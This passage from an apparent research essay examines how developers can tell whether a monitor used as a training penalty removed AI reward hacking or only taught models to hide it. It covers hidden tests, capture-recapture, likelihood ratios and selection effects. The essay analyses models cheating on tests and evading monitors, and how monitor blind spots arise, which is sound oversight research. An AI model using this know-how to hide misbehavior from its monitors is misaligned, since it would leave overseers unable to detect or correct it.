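A developer might instead collect hacks from unmonitored control runs, where they arise naturally. Wong and colleagues built a probe from the hacks in three such runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, the model's activations did not shift away from what the probe could detect. In seven runs with new random seeds, the activations shifted about as much as with the ordinary probe, although the new probe still kept hacking down. The seed mainly changes the order of the training problems, so even natural hacks from one run may not fully represent those in the next.

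The best examples are the trained model's own cases, but the developer has to find them without relying on the monitor.

### Testing the behavior directly

Hidden tests for code reveal misbehavior, as in Zhou and Tao's experiment. The developer can then check how many of these cases the monitor also flagged.

The tasks can also be impossible to complete honestly. Khursheed and colleagues used programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set, gpt-oss-20b's hack rate rose from 3% to 38% after training that rewarded hacking. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can edit the file that checks its answer. It defines the hack rate as the gap between two rewards, only one of which a model can raise by merely tampering with the check. EleutherAI raises the related idea of placing easily hackable problems,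 or "canaries," in an evaluation to reveal when cheating emerges, but treats their effectiveness as an open question.

Each of these tests covers only the behavior it was built for. A developer can write hidden tests for a sorting program, but not for whether an agent gave a misleading account of its work. A high hack rate on impossible tasks is also weak evidence of how often the model cheats when it could succeed honestly.

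Hidden tests also misclassify attempts. With read-only tests, the first 41,252 passing attempts that Jiang and colleagues labeled included 16,490 shortcuts and 8,354 honest but incorrect solutions. If we count every attempt that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones as cheating, about a third of the count is honest mistakes. Another 150 attempts took a shortcut but passed the hidden tests.

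A shortcut that fails is also easy to miss. On the problems with editable tests, the model attempted 2,478 shortcuts, but it passed the visible tests while failing the hidden ones in only 333 of them. A developer who counted only those would miss 87% of the attempts. In the comparison over time, a model that got better at cheating would then seem to cheat more, even if it tried no more often.

Jiang and colleagues therefore label what the model did, whether or not it worked. A judge, GPT-5.4, compared the original and final tests, read the final code, and received the results of the visible and hidden tests. It decided whether the files contained a shortcut. The detectors did not get the hidden test results. On a large earlier set, a second language model agreed with the judge on 95.9% of attempts, and a person assisted by a language model agreed with the final labels on 97% of a sample of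 305.

These labels still depend on a language model judge, so they are not entirely independent of the kind of monitor they are meant to check. However, the judge sees evidence that the monitored model cannot alter by wording its reasoning differently. The labels also depend on which attempts the judge reads. At first, it read mainly attempts that had passed or had changed the tests. When the researchers had it read most of the others, it found 8,413 more shortcuts, about a quarter of the final total.

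### Counting with two channels

Where no direct test exists, comparing the results of two imperfect detection methods can sometimes give an estimate of how much misbehavior both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in a first catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked. If 60% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the fish in the lake.

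Suppose a monitor finds 60 real cases of misbehavior and employees independently report 50, of which 30 are among the monitor's 60. The monitor caught 30 of the employees' 50 cases, so its recall appears to be 60%, and the total should be 60/0.6 = 100. The general formula is

total = (cases found by the first × cases found by the second) / cases found by both

The two channels found 80 different cases between them, so the estimate implies that both missed another 20.

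The cases must be real ones that reviewers have confirmed. In the earlier example with two detectors, the first flagged 679 transcripts after removal, the second flagged 1,158, and 149 were flagged by both. Applied to these raw flags, the formula gives about 5,300 cases when there are only 200, because false alarms rarely coincide. With confirmed cases only, it gives the following results:

| | Found by the first | Found by the second | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
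|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After removal | 180 | 160 | 144 | 200 | 200 |
| After concealment from the first | 189 | 1,600 | 151 | about 2,000 | 2,000 |
| After concealment from both | 189 | 332 | 151 | about 415 | 2,000 |

In the first two rows, the estimate is right even though the first detector's recall is very different. The last row is wrong by a factor of almost five. There, the second detector tends to miss the same cases as the first, so the cases it finds are disproportionately ones that the first has also found. The overlap makes the first detector's recall look like 46% when it is 9.45%. In the extreme, cases that neither channel can detect add nothing to any of the three counts, and the estimate leaves them out altogether. (Two channels that specialize in different cases would have the opposite problem, a small overlap and an estimate that is too high.)

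Shared misses are a realistic concern after training. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used as a penalty fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges from other model families, not used in those runs, fell by 30% to 34%. The margins of error are wide, and stronger judges or better prompts might have done better. But a developer who used one of these judges as the second channel would have seriously underestimated the hacking.

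A random sample of unflagged transcripts is a safer second channel, because chance alone decides which transcripts people read. In the running example, one unflagged transcript in 55 contains misbehavior after concealment, compared with one in 5,000 after removal. Reviewers who read 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts should find five or six cases after concealment, with about a 0.4% chance of finding none. After removal, they would usually find none.

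This check works only if reviewers recognize misbehavior when they read it. Many would miss one bad command in a transcript of a million characters. The check also becomes impractical when misbehavior is much rarer than 2%.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to the trade publication IT Brief Australia, the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of agent transcripts. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many because staff had tried to provoke misbehavior as a test. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and some they had not.

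The figures are good evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms at this alert level. If we assume 20 million conversations for illustration, and count each as one transcript, 1,000 alerts give a flag rate of 0.005%, and the false-positive rate can hardly be higher. A monitor with the running example's 0.5% false-positive rate would have raised 100,000 false alarms. Srivastav and colleagues found that false alarms swamp an audit for rare behavior unless their rate is extremely small, and OpenAI's system seems to meet that condition.

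The alerts alone do not show how much misbehavior there was, because estimating the total also requires the monitor's recall, which is the share of misbehavior it flags. Suppose 500 of the alerts were real cases from ordinary work. If recall was 80%, there were 625 such cases in the five months. If it was 1%, there were 50,000, with the same number of alerts.

The staff's deliberate tests are planted cases and could be used to estimate recall, but only if OpenAI reported the number of attempts as well as the number that set off an alert. The objection to planted cases would still apply, because the misbehavior an employee deliberately draws out of an agent may be quite different from what the agent does unprompted. This objection is strongest for the highest level, which has no real cases, so staged ones are the only evidence that the monitor would recognize a real one.

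The employee reports are more useful because they concern real work. The monitor found every case that employees reported, so the capture-recapture method estimates its recall at 100% and the number of missed cases at zero. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports, which IT Brief Australia does not give. If there were 3, a monitor with a recall of only 37% would still have caught them all 5% of the time. A monitor with 74% recall would have the same chance of catching all of 10 reported cases, as would one with 90% recall for 30 cases.

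Even a large number of reports would mostly show that the monitor catches what employees notice. People tend to report an agent that deletes the wrong files or openly ignores an instruction, and a monitor that reads the transcript should easily catch these cases too. If an agent did poor work and described it as complete, the employee might never find out, and the monitor might accept the same description.

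## How much weight each pattern carries

Repeating training runs, planting test cases and reading unflagged transcripts all take time and money, so a developer who notices one of the four patterns first has to decide how seriously to take it. That depends on how often the pattern appears when a model conceals misbehavior, compared with how often it appears when the misbehavior is really gone.

### The likelihood ratio

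The likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a single number. If a concealment run is a training run that ends in concealment, and a removal run is one that ends in removal, then

likelihood ratio = share of concealment runs with the pattern / share of removal runs with the pattern

Doctors use the same ratio to interpret test results. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that a ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value because the result is equally common in people with and without the disease. Likewise, a pattern that appears in 90% of concealment runs and 90% of removal runs doesn't help distinguish the two.

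The ratio tells the developer how much to change an earlier estimate:

odds after seeing the pattern = odds before × likelihood ratio

The estimate made before seeing a result can matter as much as the likelihood ratio. According to the medical primer *Likelihood ratios*, about 2.5% of people over 40 in the south Indian population have a common form of glaucoma. A positive result with a ratio of 10 raises the odds from 1:39 to 10:39, a probability of about 20%, so about four out of five people with that result don't have the disease.

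### An example with invented figures

All the percentages in this example are invented. The prior odds of concealment are 1 to 4, so one run in five ends in concealment. The last two columns give the probability a developer should assign to concealment after checking only that pattern.

| Pattern | Concealment runs with it | Removal runs with it | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent | Probability if present | Probability if absent |
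|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering below the threshold | 30% | 3% | 10 | 0.72 | 71% | 15% |
| Growing disagreement | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 | 56% | 12% |
| Fewer near misses | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.88 | 27% | 18% |
| Subtler flagged cases | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.50 | 25% | 11% |

The absence of a pattern also has a likelihood ratio. Flagged cases do not become subtler in 20% of concealment runs and 40% of removal runs, a ratio of 0.5. Not seeing subtler cases therefore halves the odds of concealment, although seeing them hardly changes the estimate.

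If the patterns are independent within each kind of run, the developer can multiply their ratios. With all four present, the odds are

1/4 × 10 × 5 × 1.5 × 1.33 = 25

or 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%. With none present, they are

1/4 × 0.72 × 0.56 × 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.044

which is a probability of about 4%.

If the flagged cases have become subtler and near misses rarer, but there is no cluster and the detectors agree as well as before, the probability of concealment is about 17%. This is slightly lower than before the developer looked, because the two weak patterns that are present are less evidence for concealment than the absence of the two strong ones is against it.

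### Patterns with a common cause

Multiplying the patterns' ratios can greatly exaggerate the evidence if the patterns are not independent. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on how laboratories should report whether honey is genuine, points out that three findings with a ratio of 5 each combine to 125 only if no finding influences the others.

The four patterns fail this condition. A cluster and a shortage of near misses are very unlikely to occur together, so in practice a developer will see at most three of the patterns in one batch. Without the near-miss pattern, the odds are 17 to 1 instead of 25 to 1.

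Other patterns may appear together because they have a common cause. For example, the company behind the monitor might silently update it during 2% of all runs, with each update producing a cluster, more disagreement and subtler flags. The percentages in the table could stay the same, with the updates accounting for some of the cases. But the three patterns would then appear together in about 2% of removal runs instead of 0.18%, and in about 13% of concealment runs instead of 12%. The odds of concealment would fall from 17 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, a probability of about 61%.

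*Honey authenticity* suggests a cautious rule of counting only one of any findings that are probably correlated. Counting only the cluster gives odds of 2.5 to 1, or 71%. Even that is too high in this example, because the other two patterns make an update a more likely explanation.

Real tests often show this kind of dependence. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* applied a model to five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. If the tests had been independent, about 49 patients should have tested positive on all five, but 69 did. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* says that tests can reasonably be assumed independent only if they are based on different biology, such as one that looks for visible tissue damage and one that detects genetic material. Clustering, near misses and subtler flags all come from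 the same monitor's scores, and disagreement comes partly from them.

An analyst can allow for dependence with a correction:

share of concealment runs with both patterns = share with one × share with the other + covariance

However, every covariance has to come from data. Four patterns form six pairs, and each pair has one covariance for concealment runs and another for removal runs. That adds twelve unknown numbers to the eight in the table.

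### When no pattern appears

The reassuring result of 4% also assumes that the patterns are independent. Spillover can lower the scores of misbehaving transcripts on every detector at once, which leaves no clustering, disagreement or subtlety to observe. Suppose this happens in all of the 20% of concealment runs in which flagged cases did not become subtler. The percentages in the table can again stay the same, but 20% of concealment runs now show none of the patterns, compared with 4.9% under independence. The figure for removal runs is still 28%. Finding none of the patterns then lowers the probability of concealment only from 20% to about 15%.

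With enough spillover, finding none of the patterns would even be evidence of concealment. If half of all concealment runs showed no pattern, compared with 28% of removal runs, finding none would raise the probability of concealment to about 31%.

### Why the real ratios are unknown

To measure the ratios, researchers would have to do many training runs, use hidden tests or something similar to find out how each one ended, and count how often each pattern appeared. Published experiments on trained-against monitors mostly report hack rates and average scores instead of these counts. Control runs can't supply them, because they show how often ordinary training produces a pattern, not how often removing the misbehavior does. For example, an agent that learns a clear rule against touching tests may lose its near misses because of the penalty, and control runs would not show that effect.

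*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) reports such a test from another part of machine learning. The researchers examined warning signals for networks that learn to summarize data without labels, using runs where they knew whether the network had got worse. They applied three standard change-detection methods to every signal, with alarm levels set on control runs. Even the best combinations, picked after the fact, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) in only 9 of 26 declines, and they also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. The four patterns might do better, but nobody has tested them in an equivalent way.

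For now, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single likelihood ratio. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Iyer and Lund, 2017) proposes a way to show how far a ratio depends on its assumptions, with examples from glass fragments and fingerprints. *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (2018) accuses Iyer and Lund of misunderstanding the likelihood ratio method, but says everyone agrees that a decision maker should not accept an expert's ratio without further consideration.

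A reasonable estimate of how often clustering appears could be anywhere from 10% to 50% for concealment runs and from 1% to 10% for removal runs. The ratio of the two rates could then be anywhere from 1 to 50, which would put the probability of concealment given a cluster between 20% and 93%.

### One run, one observation

If a developer's 100,000 transcripts all come from one training run, they provide only one observation of whether that kind of training produces a pattern. Treating them as 100,000 independent observations is a mistake that *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls pseudoreplication. Its example is a network simulation that sends a million data packets in one run, which is "one experimental unit, observed a million times." The paper recommends summarizing each run by one number and comparing those numbers.

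The formula that reduced nine judges to about two independent ones also applies to transcripts from the same run. If their scores have a correlation of only 0.01, 100,000 transcripts provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones. Adding checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, does not add much evidence either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats all the checkpoints of a run as repeated measurements of that run and adjusts its margins of error accordingly.

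The number of runs needed depends on what the researchers measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. Their accuracy varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 21 runs per group. But all three seeds always reasoned in Greek, so a single run would have been a good indication of which language the models used. Nobody knows whether the four patterns vary widely between runs, as accuracy did, or stay nearly the same, as the language did.

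A comparison of three penalized runs with three controls can't reach the usual 5% significance level, even if a pattern appears in every run of one group and none of the other. Zhou and Tao make this point about their own monitors. If the penalty has no effect, the three runs with the pattern are equally likely to be any of the 20 possible sets of three. Two of those sets split the groups perfectly, one in each direction, so p = 2/20 = 0.1. With four runs in each group, a perfect split gives p = 2/70, or about 0.03.

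The patterns in the invented table are far from perfect at separating the two kinds of run. To have an 80% chance of detecting the differences at the 5% significance level, a study would need roughly 20 runs of each kind for disagreement, 30 for clustering, 80 for subtler cases and 290 for near misses. A few runs can still prove that something is possible, and Zhou and Tao's proved that low scores can occur alongside heavy hacking.

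Showing that false alarms are rare also takes many runs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains a rule drug regulators have for side effects that do not appear in a trial. If none of n patients has the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. By this rule, showing that clusters appear in under 3% of removal runs takes about 100 removal runs without a cluster.

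Zhou and Tao's ten successful runs took about 200 GPU-hours in total, so 100 runs of that size would be feasible. But none of their runs was a clear case of removal, so collecting 100 removal runs could take many more attempts. Ratios measured on a small model also might not hold for a large one.

### Repeated looks and choices made afterwards

Checking a run many times gives an innocent pattern more chances to appear. If each check of an innocent run has a 3% chance of showing a false cluster and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 checks is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. A concealment run with a 30% chance at each check would almost certainly show at least one, so the ratio of the two chances falls from 10 to about 2. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, which makes the actual drop smaller, but a developer can't tell how much smaller without other runs to compare.

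Trying several analyses also weakens the evidence. The developer can vary the width of the bins, the edges of the near-miss band, the fitted curve, the measure of disagreement and the definition of a subtle case. Even if all of these are fixed, the developer can still look for four patterns. In the invented figures, at least one of the four appears in 95% of concealment runs and 72% of removal runs, a ratio of only 1.3. A report that a model "showed a sign of concealment" therefore means very little unless the developer also reports how many signs they looked for.

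Researchers sometimes can't avoid choosing a criterion after seeing their results. Zhou and Tao counted hacking as having begun once the share of solutions passing the hidden tests stayed below 10% for five consecutive steps. They disclose that they chose this rule after seeing their runs, and they repeated the analysis with nine combinations of percentage and number of steps. The date of onset changed, but the same runs qualified every time. This is reasonable protection against a lucky choice, but not against a fault shared by all nine rules.

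It is better to write down the analysis before training begins, including:

- the version of each monitor, its threshold and its instructions
- the penalty, and which patterns it should produce
- the bins, the near-miss band, the measure of disagreement and the rubric for subtle cases
- the number of control runs and the dates of the checks
- the result that will count as an alarm, and what happens after one

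The developer can account for repeated checks by recording the largest excess below the threshold at any of the 20 checks in each control run, then setting the alarm level above the highest of these values. With ten control runs, an eleventh of the same kind would exceed that level about one time in eleven. This false-alarm rate is rather high, but the developer knows what it is.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives an example of choosing an alarm threshold carefully. Its monitor predicts how often a model will give misaligned answers and raises an alarm when the prediction exceeds a set percentage. To choose that percentage, the researchers fitted the monitor to runs with two random seeds and tested it on runs with a third, rotating which seed was held out. Testing on other checkpoints from the same runs would have made the monitor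 look more accurate than it is. Thresholds of 5% and 6% scored almost the same, and the researchers chose 6% because it missed fewer dangerous checkpoints.

### When developers select models by the patterns

A pattern can lose its value as evidence once developers use it to decide which models to keep. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that if researchers repeatedly use a test set to choose between models, the test set becomes an implicit part of training. Similarly, a developer who keeps adjusting the training until no cluster or disagreement appears may end up with a model that conceals misbehavior but shows neither sign. If this process can remove the patterns from any concealment run, their absence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the probability of concealment stays at about 20%.

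*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that it matters how the developer selects. It imagines a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. If a developer trains a model with a random idea, discards it if it fails, and tries again with another random idea, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

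10/90 × 90/10 = 1

or 50%. Discarding failures does not change the test's likelihood ratio, because nothing pushes any individual model toward passing. But if the developer penalizes failure during training, and a small change is enough to turn a misaligned model that fails into one that passes, the post expects the probability to stay near 10%. It admits that this second figure is an intuition about how training behaves and does not follow mathematically from the setup. It also admits that a weak test is little use either way. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned.

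The same reasoning applies to the four patterns. If we use the invented figures and assume independence, a developer who discards every run showing any of them will keep about 23% of runs, and about 4% of those will involve concealment. This is no worse than the 4% for a single run without patterns.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects that successive runs are not independent. They usually share most of their design, so every failure is also evidence that the whole approach is bad, and the developer should lower the prior odds before trying again. The reply also questions whether developers could afford many failures if each run cost $10 billion. In the post's example, only 18% of models pass, so a developer would need five or six runs on average to get one that passes.

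Its other objection is that training on a test can make more models aligned, which may matter more than keeping the test useful. Suppose a penalty made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. That would be better than discarding the models that fail, which would raise the share to 50%. OpenAI's March 2025 experiment found a small effect of this kind, since the penalty removed some of the cheating. The objection is sound, but a developer who trains on the test needs another way to find out whether the share of aligned models has risen.

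Occasional checks can still be worthwhile if they stop a bad run early. According to the reply, rejecting models early in training, while they are less able to get around a test, probably works better than rejecting them at the end. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) offers some support for stopping early. In its experiments with medical fine-tuning, an alignment test identified a safe early checkpoint for 11 of 12 open models. However, the test did not look for patterns in a monitor's scores.

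Stopping a run also requires less evidence than accusing a model of concealment. If the developer checks five times, with an independent 3% chance of a false cluster each time, the developer will stop about 14% of honest runs without good reason. That rate may be acceptable when a stop means a day of reading transcripts, but would be much harder to accept if it meant abandoning the model.

The danger comes from using the same checks to choose the best-looking checkpoint. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* examined which checkpoint each of its signals would have led to. In every run with a decline, two of the signals, including the ordinary training loss, led to a checkpoint at or after the start of the decline, because they kept improving while the network got worse. The result was as bad as taking the final checkpoint. A developer can limit this danger by using some checks to stop runs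 and keeping others unused until the end.

### The four patterns compared

| Pattern | What it assumes | Strongest innocent cause | How concealment can occur without it | Best check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering just below the threshold | A fixed penalty at a cutoff, and scores that can shift finely enough to land just below it | Round numbers or limits in the monitor's instructions | A growing penalty pushes scores far below the threshold | Move the threshold between runs, then read a sample from the band |
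| Growing disagreement between detectors | The held-out detector still catches the misbehavior | A new style or new tasks cause false alarms in one detector | Spillover lowers the scores on both detectors | Read the transcripts that only the held-out detector flags, and measure its recall again |
| Fewer near misses | An honest model would still act ambiguously in borderline situations | The model has learned a clear rule that rules out borderline acts | All the scores fall together, so the ratio of near misses to flags stays the same or rises | Compare the ratio with control runs, and add tasks that only a cheating model can pass |
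| Flagged cases becoming subtler | Removal would eliminate overt and subtle cases at the same rate | Training removes the overt cases first | Subtle cases also escape the monitor, so the remaining flags look no different | Count subtle cases per 1,000 transcripts, with old and new ones mixed and unlabeled |
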